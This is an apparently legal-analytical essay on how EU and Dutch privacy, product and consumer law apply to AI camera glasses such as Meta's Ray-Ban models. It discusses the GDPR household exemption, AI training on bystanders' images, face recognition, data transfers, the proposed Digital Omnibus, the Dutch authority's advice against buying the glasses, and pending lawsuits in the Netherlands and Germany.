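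### Whether the upload ends the wearer's exemption

The tourist made the request for his own benefit and will not show the image to anyone. Authorities disagree on whether the household exemption still covers him after the upload.

Hamburg's authority says the wearer's use is not purely private if Meta may train on his exchange with the AI assistant. According to PPC Land, it reasons that the data then leave his private sphere and go to a global technology company for a purpose unrelated to his private activity. In its view, he and Meta become joint controllers for the training data about other people. The authority also doubts that the use is private when training is off. It compares a commuter who can have the assistant analyse strangers' faces, clothing or conversations to someone operating a body-worn camera. Vonne Laan's advice against sharing such images with the manufacturer leads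 to a similar result.

On this view, a wearer who has never changed the default setting needs a legal basis to ask the assistant about a building whenever strangers are in view. Hamburg's authority thinks the wearer will hardly ever have a legal basis for using the footage for training. That would extend the AP's conclusion, "almost always prohibited", from filming people to a common use of the assistant.

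Arguably, sending footage to an AI service does not by itself end the household exemption. Under recital 18 of the GDPR, companies that provide the means for private processing remain bound by the regulation. This rule would make little sense if private people lost their exemption by using those companies. People also routinely give vendors information about others, for instance when they store their address book online or use webmail, so little would be left of the exemption if every upload ended it. The EDPB's example of private translation supports the same reading, since translation software often runs on a vendor's server.

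One could accept both positions, because the EDPB's example is about getting an answer, while Hamburg's firmest conclusion is about training. A wearer would then be exempt if he had objected to training, but not if he had kept the default setting.

The exemption should normally apply when the footage is used only to answer the tourist's question. It is less clear whether it applies when Meta also uses the footage for training. *Fashion ID* supports Hamburg's position, because the tourist makes the strangers' data available to Meta by using the assistant. But the shop in that case had installed the button to promote its products, whereas the tourist gains nothing directly from the training and may not know about it. Meta chose the default and can change it for everyone at once, so it makes more sense to hold Meta responsible. Hamburg's position is more convincing for wearers who know that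 training is on and still point the assistant at strangers.

In the press reports of its two statements, the AP does not say who is responsible when footage goes to an AI service. According to ANP, the AP warned in September that the privacy rules apply once a wearer "shares" images, but it is unclear from the reports whether uploading them to the vendor counts as sharing. In November the AP complained that users learn too little about who receives their data. That is mainly a criticism of vendors, and it would be awkward to hold users responsible for recipients they had no way of knowing about.

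### Training a model on the image

Identifying a building for a tourist and improving a commercial AI model are different purposes. The GDPR lets a controller reuse data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the people concerned consent, or a specific law permits the reuse. Under Article 6(4), the controller judges compatibility by considering the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.

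Most of these factors count against the vendor. The women on the steps have no relationship with Meta and could not expect footage of them to help build its products. One of the three strangers is a child. The consequences may also last, because models can retain personal data from training material and sometimes reproduce it later. The strongest factor in a vendor's favour would be a safeguard that reliably removed faces and voices before training.

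A vendor might try to avoid the compatibility test by announcing from the start that it collects images both to answer questions and to train models, so that training is not a new purpose. This would be no easier than meeting the test, because the vendor would need a legal basis for training from the moment of capture and would have to tell the strangers about it then.

According to PPC Land, Meta trains its AI on European users' content and voice interactions with its assistant unless they object, a policy it announced in April 2025 and began to apply on 27 May 2025. Only the user of the assistant can object this way. Other people who appear in the material have to use a separate procedure, which Hamburg's authority found considerably more cumbersome and which does not work retroactively.

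The EDPB has not ruled out legitimate interest as a basis for training AI models. Euronews (2024) reported that an EDPB opinion of December 2024 set out a three-stage test and left room for national authorities to apply it. The EDPB is much more doubtful about glasses. Rijo quotes its October statement as calling legitimate interest "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training, and reports its view that consent from people other than the user is hard to obtain. According to MLex, Hamburg similarly concluded that Meta will usually lack a legal basis to train on these recordings.

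Meta can cite a May 2025 ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, which allowed it to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adult users on the basis of legitimate interest. Hamburg's authority replies that those users had an account, had published the posts themselves, and could learn about the plan and object before it started. None of this applies to the boy with the bicycle. The distinction is persuasive because informing users and letting them object was part of what made the balance between Meta's interests and theirs acceptable.

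Web scraping is a closer comparison, since companies that copy websites to train AI also collect data about people who don't know it. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), such a company may rely on legitimate interest if it meets all three conditions. The board recommends measures such as filtering out certain kinds of data and anonymising the rest. It also accepts that informing each person may be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A vendor of glasses could use similar filters, but it has a weaker case for not informing each person, because its own product creates the images, whereas scrapers copy pages that somebody had already put online.

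The accounts from annotators in Nairobi are a reason not to rely too heavily on filters. They don't show how often filtering fails, but if reviewers could read bank card details, the filter missed information that any privacy filter should catch.

### Objecting to a recording nobody noticed

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to respond to objections under Article 21, as a wearer does. The right to object protects the women on the steps only if they know about the image, know which company has it, and object before the company trains on it.

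Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who heads the German organisation HateAid, told Soares that the first hurdle is knowing that someone has filmed you. In a HateAid study, 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. The light can stay off when the wearer asks the assistant a question, so even someone who knows what it means may see no signal. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that it is also very hard to prove that a company has used your data for training.

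Suppose one of the women asks Meta the next day whether it has an image of her. Meta doesn't know her name, and Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a company to gather extra data just to identify someone. She could send a photo of herself, but to find her Meta would have to run face recognition on millions of images, including those of people who never asked. Searching by time and place would be less intrusive, but if she doesn't know them, her right to object is nearly useless.

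On 26 November, Dutch groups including the Consumentenbond asked a court in Amsterdam to bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands, and made other demands about the glasses. A general ban on such training would not depend on each bystander noticing the filming. Soares reports that a ruling should come by 24 December.

### When a face becomes biometric data

A photo of a face is personal data. It becomes biometric data only when software measures the face and turns the measurements into a template that can establish or confirm who someone is. Software that only detects a face to mask it does not create such a template.

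Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person, with a limited number of exceptions that do not include legitimate interest. The obvious exception is explicit consent, but a recognition system has to measure every face in view to find a match. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the EDPB described a hotel that recognises VIP guests by their faces, and concluded that the hotel needs consent from all the guests it scans. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but under the EDPB's guidelines, merely walking into a camera's range does not count.

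Sources disagree on whether Meta's glasses have had face recognition. Nicolaus (2026), reporting the Hamburg authority's findings in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, writes that the glasses are even designed for it. PPC Land's more detailed account supports a weaker claim. Investigators found database tables in the app with names such as "face" and "face_group", but the tables were empty and the authority could not confirm that identification was active. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and the magazine WIRED reported in June 2026 that recognition software was present and that someone could trigger it manually to identify people the camera had captured before. Meta changed the software later that month. Both findings may be correct, because they could concern different versions of the software.

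If the tourist's glasses had working face recognition, they could name the two women as well as the building. Hamburg's authority says that both Meta and the wearer would then have to comply with Article 9. This assumes that the wearer is not exempt. A blind man who uses the function only to recognise his sister has a good claim to the exemption, even though the glasses also measure the faces of strangers around her. The vendor could not claim the exemption if it did the matching on its servers.

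If the matching took place entirely on the glasses and the vendor never received the data, it would be harder to call the vendor a controller. That design would help privacy by keeping faces off the vendor's servers, but if the wearer were also exempt from the GDPR, it could leave nobody answerable under that law to the strangers being filmed.

### Servers and reviewers outside the EU

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A transfer is simplest if the European Commission has decided that the receiving country protects data adequately. Without such a decision, companies mostly use standard contract clauses approved by the Commission. They must also check that the receiving country's law doesn't make the clauses ineffective, for instance by giving its security services unlimited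 access to the data.

Giving someone in another country access to an image counts as a transfer, so these rules apply even if the image is stored in Europe. In 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data were sufficiently protected there. The rules also apply when an annotator in Nairobi opens a clip stored on a Swedish server. According to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*, members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission for clarity after the reports about Kenya. Unless the Commission has approved Kenya's level of protection, Meta needs contract clauses with its contractor or another valid safeguard.

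The AP saw one pair of glasses communicating with a server in China, which has no EU adequacy decision. If a European subsidiary of the vendor sends the images there, the transfer rules apply to that subsidiary. If the wearer's phone sends them straight to a company in China, it is less clear who must comply. An exempt wearer has no duties under the GDPR, but any other wearer would be the exporter and would need contract clauses with the vendor, which private customers never negotiate.

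The company in China may still fall under the GDPR directly, because the regulation covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A vendor could object that it offers its service only to the wearer, not to the strangers being filmed. This reading is unattractive because it would protect the customer but not the people he films, though the wording leaves some room for it. Meta can't use this argument, because an Irish company runs its European services.

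### The pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its promoters expect it to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The member states agreed on their position on the data rules on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, a new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. They would not need consent but would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned. Many companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, although lawyers dispute whether they may, so the article would mainly settle that it can be a legal basis.

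For sensitive data such as health information, the Council wants a narrower exception. Companies could not deliberately collect such data for training, but the exception would cover small amounts that ended up in the training material by accident. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output. This could matter when someone wearing the glasses asks a question in a hospital waiting room.

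Supporters of the Digital Omnibus mainly give economic reasons. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects lower compliance costs and more competitiveness and innovation. His colleague Helen McEntee said the package would make it easier for businesses to operate across Europe while keeping high privacy standards. White also reports that the Council wants to allow sensitive data in biometric verification. Verification normally means checking that people are who they claim to be, as when they unlock their phones, so this change would not obviously permit glasses to identify strangers.

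Critics fear that the article will decide the balance in advance. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that AI processing would become automatically lawful, including for people who have never been customers of an AI company. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this a "digital expropriation" that mostly benefits large American companies. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), European education unions protested against an earlier leaked draft. Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent.

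"Automatically lawful" goes too far if the balancing test stays in place, as KIberblick explains it does. But noyb has a point that explicitly mentioning AI training in the law would strengthen AI companies' legal position. A vendor could tell a court that legislators had already recognised its interest in training, and that only exceptional facts should outweigh it. It is arguably exceptional that the people in the images don't know they are being recorded.

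The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to AI processing. The Council replaced it with a reference to the existing Article 21, which lets a company continue if it has compelling grounds. Accounts of this change seem to conflict because some compare it with the Commission's proposal and others with current law. Soares describes it as removing the unconditional right, but bystanders do not have that right today, so they would lose a proposed improvement rather than an existing protection. KIberblick says the right to object would apply whatever legal basis the company used, which would make it slightly broader than it is now, while noyb thinks the reference adds nothing. The difference is small for the women on the steps, because even an unconditional right is of little use to people who don't know there is anything to object to.

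The changes are not law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the position's supporters. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and then has to negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until new rules take effect, vendors have to justify training on bystanders' images under the current GDPR.

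## Why the authority advised against buying and did not seek a ban

On 19 November the AP advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for the time being. The advice is not binding, and shops can still sell the glasses. Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, came closest to explaining why the AP did not seek a ban. She said in the press release, carried by Leudal.nieuws.nl, that society has to learn to deal with risky AI products like these. In her view, banning everything gives some breathing space at first but cannot be sustained. She wants people to work together on awareness, resilience and a sense of ethics.

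The campaigners want only one kind of product off the shelves, and that ban would be easier to maintain than a general ban on risky AI. Her remark makes more sense as a point about how quickly new products appear. Cameras will probably turn up in earbuds, pendants and other wearables, and an authority that bans each one separately will always be late. But a ban on a feature, such as the one Germany has had for years on cameras disguised as everyday objects, would also apply to products that don't exist yet.

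The AP also acknowledged that the glasses have legitimate uses, for instance for people with poor sight or limited literacy. This is a good argument against a ban, though the AP did not present it as one. A blind man who can have street signs read aloud to him gains more from the glasses than most wearers do, and he has fewer alternatives. The words "for general use" presumably allow an exception for him. The AP added that reliability is especially important for these users. Its tests give them reason to hesitate, since someone who can't read a medicine leaflet can't check whether the assistant has interpreted it correctly.

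In the rest of the release, the AP mostly makes requests. It wants makers to fit a recording light that bystanders can see and wearers can't easily hide. Makers should also tell users who receives their data and why, secure their products properly, and show that they comply with EU rules, including the AI Act. If they did all this, the AP would have little reason to keep advising against buying the glasses. Its claim that filming people in public is almost always prohibited would not change, because none of these improvements gives a wearer a legal basis for filming.

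The AP asked Dutch and European politicians to consider its results when they make policy on the glasses. It needed no special power to ask them for a sales ban as well, so the limits on its powers can explain only why it did not impose a ban itself. Verdier's remark better explains why it did not ask for one.

### House rules

The AP's most concrete advice is that people who own or manage premises should forbid visitors to wear or use camera glasses. In September it had recommended this to hospitals, courts and religious buildings in particular, according to Dagblad010. Forbidding people to wear the glasses is stricter than forbidding them to film, but easier to enforce, because staff can't tell whether the camera is on.

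Owners can ban the glasses through house rules without relying on privacy law, because they can generally set the terms of entry, and a visitor who refuses to leave may be trespassing. A sauna owner can therefore also act against a wearer who films other guests and keeps the footage to himself, even though the GDPR may not apply to him. Bits of Freedom reports that many organisations, including concert venues and saunas, have already banned the glasses this way.

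Staff can enforce house rules only if they recognise the glasses, and most people can't do that with confidence. Some glasses also have prescription lenses, so their wearers can't simply leave them in a locker. A hospital that turned away a blind visitor because of his glasses could itself breach Dutch equal treatment law, which requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for people with disabilities. Nobody sets house rules for a shopping street, where most of the filming the AP warned about in September takes place.

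### What the AP can order

The AP has not said that limits on its powers kept it from seeking a ban. The explanation below is based on an analysis of the law, and the AP's own reasoning may have been different.

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data. Selling a pair of glasses doesn't involve processing the data of anyone they later film, so a shop doesn't breach the GDPR by selling them. The corrective powers in Article 58 likewise concern processing. An authority can warn or reprimand a controller, order it to comply with the rules or erase data, restrict or ban its processing, stop transfers to other countries, and impose a fine, but it cannot take a product off the market.

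According to Security Management, the AP can set a deadline for ending a violation and make the offender pay for missing it. It can also forbid someone to process certain data. It imposes a fine only after finding at least one serious violation. In 2024 it imposed six fines, four orders backed by a penalty payment and seven reprimands, a small number for an authority that supervises almost every organisation in the country.

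A ban on processing can come close to a ban on a product when the product depends entirely on the company's processing, as a chatbot does. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. A similar order against a vendor of glasses could stop the assistant from analysing images with recognisable strangers in them. But the glasses would still record video and send it to the wearer's phone, which is what worries bystanders most.

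Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, but a manufacturer that never receives any footage is not a controller. Recital 78 only encourages such manufacturers to take privacy into account.

### Ireland's lead role

The AP also can't freely use its powers against Meta. When a company processes data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead under Article 56. For Meta, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. The AP can pass on complaints, share its findings and object to a draft Irish decision. If the authorities can't agree, the EDPB settles the dispute, which can take years.

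Article 66 offers a faster procedure. In exceptional circumstances, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. Norway's authority used this procedure in July 2023 to stop Meta from targeting people in Norway with behavioural advertising without their consent. By the end of October the EDPB had decided that the ban should cover the whole European Economic Area. In 2021 Hamburg's authority provisionally barred Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data, but the EDPB found that the conditions for final measures were not met.

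The Norwegian authority could build on Irish decisions that had already found Meta in breach, but the AP has nothing comparable on the glasses. It could argue that it can't wait for Ireland because every week of training on bystanders' images does damage that is hard to undo. But according to Bits of Freedom's campaign page *Gluurbril*, Meta's AI glasses have been in Dutch shops since 2025, and sales tripled that year. The AP would have some difficulty claiming urgency after watching this for more than a year. A provisional ban on training alone would have a better chance than one on the whole service, because the EDPB doubts that vendors have a legal basis for the training.

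The AP has more freedom to act against a vendor with no establishment in the EU, because no other authority takes the lead, but it is harder to make such a vendor comply. When the AP fined the American face-search company Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, the company called the decision unenforceable. The lead authority system also doesn't stop the AP from acting against a Dutch wearer, though that is difficult for other reasons.

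### Which regulators can stop sales

Other EU laws regulate products themselves, and the authorities that enforce those laws can order a maker to withdraw or recall a product. The Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure, enforces the rules for radio equipment, which includes anything with Bluetooth or wifi. Since August 2025, the EU's radio rules have required internet-connected wearables to have safeguards for personal data and privacy.

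The AP found that a stranger nearby could take control of several of the glasses, which looks like the kind of fault these rules should prevent. The AP could give the RDI its evidence, including the brand names it has withheld from the public. The RDI could then require the makers to fix the fault, and could stop sales if they refused. But the makers might fix it with a software update within weeks, and the glasses would film strangers as easily as before.

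The radio rules wouldn't help much with that, because their privacy requirement protects the user and the subscriber and doesn't mention people whom the user films. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, will apply in full from December 2027, and the RDI is the intended Dutch supervisor for that law too. It requires products to process no more data than their purpose needs, but a maker could reply that a camera's purpose is to film what is in front of it.

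The AI Act divides supervision further. In 2024 the AP and the RDI advised the government to have the existing product inspectorates supervise AI in regulated products, and to have the AP supervise most other high-risk uses and the prohibited ones. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models and has powers over systems that a company builds on its own model, such as Meta's assistant. A general assistant in glasses isn't normally a high-risk system, so the Act's strictest requirements don't apply to it. This would be different if the glasses recognised people's emotions or identified them by their faces.

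The invented ambulance might also concern the NVWA, which enforces general product safety rules in the Netherlands. Dutch regulators can therefore probably stop the sale of glasses that endanger or expose their buyers, but none has a clear power to stop sales on the grounds that the glasses film other people.

### What 553 complaints led to

Enforcing the rules against individual wearers would be slow and expensive. The AP's experience with cameras on houses gives an idea of how slow. *Deurbelcamera's, burenruzie of massasurveillance*, Heijungs's presentation of the AP's approach, reports that the AP received 553 complaints about neighbours' cameras and doorbells in 2025. Of these, 484 concerned neighbours' cameras, and the other 69 fell into two overlapping categories for doorbells.

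According to Heijungs, complaints about cameras often come from neighbours' quarrels that have got out of hand. A complaint alone usually doesn't give the AP enough to judge whether the filming is lawful. The AP has to know what the camera records, how long the owner keeps the footage and why he installed it, and the neighbour can't supply that information. Investigating further takes a relatively large amount of staff time. Many owners also believe they are acting properly, because they trust the experts who advised them, and neighbourhood police officers sometimes encourage people to install cameras.

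Van Trigt (2026), in *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's*, reports that the AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible GDPR violations in 2025, 75% more than the year before. Cameras at homes therefore account for only about 4% of the total. The AP also struggles to deal with more obvious violations. According to Security Management, it gets more and more reports of cameras with face recognition in public places, which privacy law does not allow, but it lacks the capacity to deal with them.

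A complaint about glasses would be harder to investigate than one about a doorbell camera, which has a fixed address. If the man outside the pharmacy noticed the woman filming and reported her, he could describe only a stranger with dark frames. Even if the AP found her, it would have to establish what she had done with the clip before it knew whether the GDPR applied to her. If she had kept it on her phone, she would probably be exempt, and the AP would have spent weeks on a case in which it had no power to act.

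Someone who posts prank videos under his own name is much easier to act against. The evidence is online, the household exemption doesn't apply, and the account identifies him. Fining a few such creators or issuing orders against them would take the AP little effort compared with tracing passers-by, and would show other wearers what is prohibited. The difficulty of policing millions of private clips doesn't explain why the AP has announced no case of this kind.

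For doorbells, the AP chose to talk to the police, to get better information to buyers through sellers and developers, and to make citizens more resilient. Its approach to the glasses is very similar, and Verdier also spoke of resilience. The AP must consider the subject important, because Heijungs lists mass surveillance in private and public places and the rapid spread of AI among its three priorities for 2026.

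### The objection from Bits of Freedom

Bits of Freedom published its response on the same day as the advice. Its director, Evelyn Austin, argues that the AP's one clear task is to protect citizens by enforcing privacy law, and that it refuses to do so. She notes that the AP says filming others is almost always prohibited and describes the risks as "very large and far-reaching", and argues that an authority that believes both should get the glasses off the market. Bits of Freedom had already urged the AP in 2025 to act before people got used to the glasses.

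The best argument for not seeking a ban is that a product can be legal even if people often use it illegally. The glasses also have lawful uses, such as playing music, filming the wearer's own children and reading a menu aloud to someone who can't see it. The GDPR lets the AP act against the people and companies that process data unlawfully, but leaves decisions about sales to legislators and other regulators.

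How convincing Austin's argument is depends on what the AP meant in September. If nearly all filming of other people is illegal, the camera in these glasses has hardly any lawful use in a busy street, and selling glasses that hide it is hard to defend. If the AP meant that wearers can hardly ever publish such footage, the camera has plenty of lawful uses and a warning against buying the glasses is a reasonable response. Austin's argument therefore works best against a literal reading of the AP's headline, though the AP invited the argument by choosing that headline.

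The reply also doesn't address the more modest complaint that the AP has done less than it could. It could have asked the Irish authority to investigate, tried the urgency procedure against AI training, or started a case against a Dutch creator. It may be taking such steps privately, but it has announced none. According to Netkwesties, the government told parliament in September that it was sensible to wait for the EDPB's findings before starting an investigation. The EDPB published its statement on 13 October, so that is no longer a reason to wait.

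Some businesses have acted without being ordered to. Soares reports that in October Hans Anders, a chain of opticians, stopped selling Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in the Netherlands and Belgium. The AP's advice came later, so it didn't prompt the decision, but the decision suggests that public pressure can reduce supply. Such pressure can't end supply completely, because the remaining shops and foreign websites can serve the same customers.

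### How much support a ban has in parliament

Bits of Freedom also writes that a majority of the Tweede Kamer wants the glasses to disappear. It cites no vote and is campaigning for a ban, so the claim needs better evidence.

Zwinkels, a Christian Democrat, proposed a more limited motion on 9 November during a debate on the economic affairs budget. *Kamerstuk 37020-XIII, nr. 22* (Zwinkels, 2026) calls on the government to examine with other EU countries whether extra product requirements or product bans could help prevent covert observation and digital intimidation. She argues that individual citizens can't be solely responsible for protecting themselves, and that makers and developers are responsible too. This usefully corrects Verdier's emphasis on resilience, since a bystander can't do much to resist a camera he doesn't notice. But even if a majority backed the motion, it would have voted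 only for an inquiry, and Dutch motions don't bind the government.

EU law gives the Netherlands a good reason to consider a ban together with other countries. If equipment meets the EU's radio rules, a member state can't block it on grounds those rules already cover. Bystanders' privacy arguably falls outside those grounds, so the rules might allow a Dutch ban. But the government would have to notify the European Commission of the draft and normally wait at least three months before adopting it, and a maker could still challenge the ban as a barrier to trade.

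### The case in Amsterdam

A court could act sooner, because three Dutch organisations have asked a judge in Amsterdam to stop the sale of Meta's glasses: the Consumentenbond, the foundation The Firewall, and Offlimits, which helps victims of online abuse. NPO Radio 1's *Rechter beslist over verbod op Meta-bril* (2026) confirms that they argued their case on 26 November. According to The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*, the court heard two lawsuits together, both against Meta and its eyewear partner EssilorLuxottica. Both are summary proceedings, in which a judge can impose provisional measures quickly. The court had not ruled by early December. The claimants expected a ruling on 10 December, but Soares gives 24 December as the latest date.

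The Firewall's *Stop de Meta AI bril* sets out five demands:

- Meta and EssilorLuxottica must stop selling glasses in the Netherlands that can record people unnoticed without their explicit prior consent.
- Meta must change the glasses already in use so that they record only people who have given such consent, or whose parents have.
- Meta may not process recordings of people living in the Netherlands without a valid legal basis.
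- It may not send the data to countries outside Europe that protect privacy poorly.
- It may not train AI on the recordings.

The claimants would accept an exception for people with a visual impairment who use camera glasses on medical advice, if the judge considers it necessary. These glasses could describe the surroundings aloud but could not make recordings. This is a sensible way to keep the most valuable use and remove the most worrying one, though it would exclude people with limited literacy, whom the AP also mentioned.

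According to Nieuws.nl's *Meta* (2026), Meta's lawyers told the court that a provider isn't responsible for misuse of its product. They argued that anyone who really wants to can misuse any product, that Meta takes measures against misuse, and that a ban would harm the great majority of users, who bought the glasses for legitimate reasons. They added that a ban would solve nothing because many other companies sell similar glasses.

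The argument about misuse has some force against the first demand, which goes further than the GDPR, because the GDPR doesn't require explicit consent from everyone in a private holiday video. The argument is weaker if Meta's own design makes misuse easy. Hart van Nederland's *Consumentenbond wil verbod op camerabril Meta* (2026) reports the Consumentenbond's claim that people can still make videos with a sticker over the light, although Meta claims the camera stops working when someone tampers with it. The argument doesn't address the last three demands, which concern what Meta itself does with the recordings.

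The other vendors are a practical problem for the claimants, since a judgment binds only the companies they sued. But the existence of other vendors can't justify a violation by Meta, and a ruling against the best-known brand would probably worry the rest.

The second demand may be the hardest to carry out. Glasses that recorded only people who had consented would have to identify everyone in front of them. The obvious way is face recognition, which also requires explicit consent from everyone it scans. In practice Meta would have to switch the camera off, and The Firewall's heading for this demand refers to disabling the glasses.

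A civil judge is not bound by Ireland's lead role, because people can sue a company under the GDPR in the country where they live. Dutch judges have also ordered Meta to change its products before. In October 2025, in summary proceedings brought by Bits of Freedom, the same court ordered Meta to give Dutch Facebook and Instagram users a simple and lasting way to choose a timeline that doesn't rely on profiling. Stopping sales nationwide before a full trial would be a much heavier measure than changing a menu, so an order against AI training seems more likely.

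The Firewall says that though the Netherlands has good laws, the group has to litigate because regulators don't do their work. That is partly fair, since Dutch privacy law is strict enough for a strong case on AI training. But no Dutch law plainly prohibits selling these glasses, so the claimants need a judge to derive a prohibition from more general rules.

### Utrecht's inquiry

Utrecht is examining whether it can ban the glasses in municipal buildings and restrict covert filming through its general bylaw, according to Hartholt's *Utrecht onderzoekt verbod op gluurbrillen, VNG zag eerder geen noodzaak* (2026). The association of Dutch municipalities had earlier seen no need for specific rules. The inquiry follows questions from a councillor, Leon Boelens, who worries about people filming children in swimming pools, according to Dagblad010's *Utrecht onderzoekt als eerste gemeente verbod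 op 'gluurbril'* (2026). As far as Bits of Freedom knows, Utrecht is the first Dutch municipality to take action. The city had not imposed a ban when these reports appeared on 11 November.

The ban in city-managed buildings would be easy because it is a house rule. A bylaw for the street is more attractive because the city's enforcement officers could deal with a wearer on the spot, which the AP can't do, but it is also legally riskier. A municipality can add to national law but can't contradict it, and the Criminal Code already covers some covert filming. In 2019 an appeal court set aside Rotterdam's bylaw against street harassment because only parliament can restrict freedom of expression in that way. Secretly filming someone is further from expression than shouting at them, but a street photographer or journalist could make a similar argument.

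### Germany's ban on disguised cameras

Germany already has the kind of law that would make a sales ban possible. Its act on data protection in telecommunications and digital services prohibits making, selling, importing or owning certain disguised transmitting devices. The ban covers devices that look like another object or are hidden in an everyday one, if they are also particularly suited to and intended for secretly listening to private conversations or taking pictures of people without their noticing. The federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, enforces it. In 2017 the regulator used an earlier version of the law against My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone and an open Bluetooth connection, and told parents to destroy the doll.

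Glasses with a camera in the frame seem to fit the first part of the definition. But the Bundesnetzagentur holds that the ban doesn't cover glasses with a recording light, because a device that signals when it is recording isn't intended for secret recording. This reading of "intended" is defensible but relies heavily on the light. Most of the pairs the AP tested kept filming with the light covered, and according to Hamburg's authority, the light on newer Ray-Ban Meta glasses stays off while the assistant analyses an image. The Bundesnetzagentur's argument doesn't work for that function, at least if the analysis counts as taking a picture.

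Germany's ban on such devices hasn't kept these glasses out of the shops. A Dutch law modelled on it would need to define what a light must do for a device to be exempt, or apply whether or not the device has a light.

German organisations have also taken legal action. In August HateAid filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, and it wants a sales ban on one Ray-Ban Meta model. On 24 November vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, sued Ray-Ban for not warning buyers that wearing the glasses in public can break privacy law. It has also begun a case against Meta over advertising it considers misleading. Soares reports all three actions, and none had produced a ruling by early December.

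The vzbv's approach could also work in the Netherlands. It requires proof only that sellers leave out something a buyer would want to know, not that selling the glasses is illegal. If the AP is right that filming others is almost always prohibited, that is among the most important facts about the product for a customer. Another authority, the Autoriteit Consument & Markt, is responsible for Dutch consumer law and could require shops to display a warning. A notice about the limits of lawful filming would make the glasses less appealing without a ban.

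### The answer from Brussels

The Consumentenbond said in September that a ban should come at European level. In October BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, wrote to two European commissioners and the chair of the EDPB. It warned that hidden cameras with AI could make covert surveillance normal, and asked the EU to assess the risks and strengthen safeguards, according to BEUC's *Covert surveillance through "smart" glasses must not become the norm in Europe*.

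Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have since called for a coordinated EU position. According to Soares, they are concerned about face recognition, gaps in the protection of bystanders and new forms of violence against women. The coordinated position could be anything from shared guidance to a ban.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, responded around the start of December at a meeting of national ministers. She acknowledged that safeguards are necessary and said the glasses must comply with EU law and fundamental rights, even if they benefit medicine and people with disabilities. But she said she was confident in the existing rules.

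That confidence is reasonable for vendors' use of the images, provided that Ireland enforces the GDPR, but less reasonable for the camera itself. A wearer who keeps his footage private is probably exempt from the GDPR, a maker that never receives the footage isn't a controller, and the privacy requirement for radio equipment protects only the user of the glasses. The EU could close this gap without a ban by extending that requirement to the people the user films, but the Commission would have to propose the change first.
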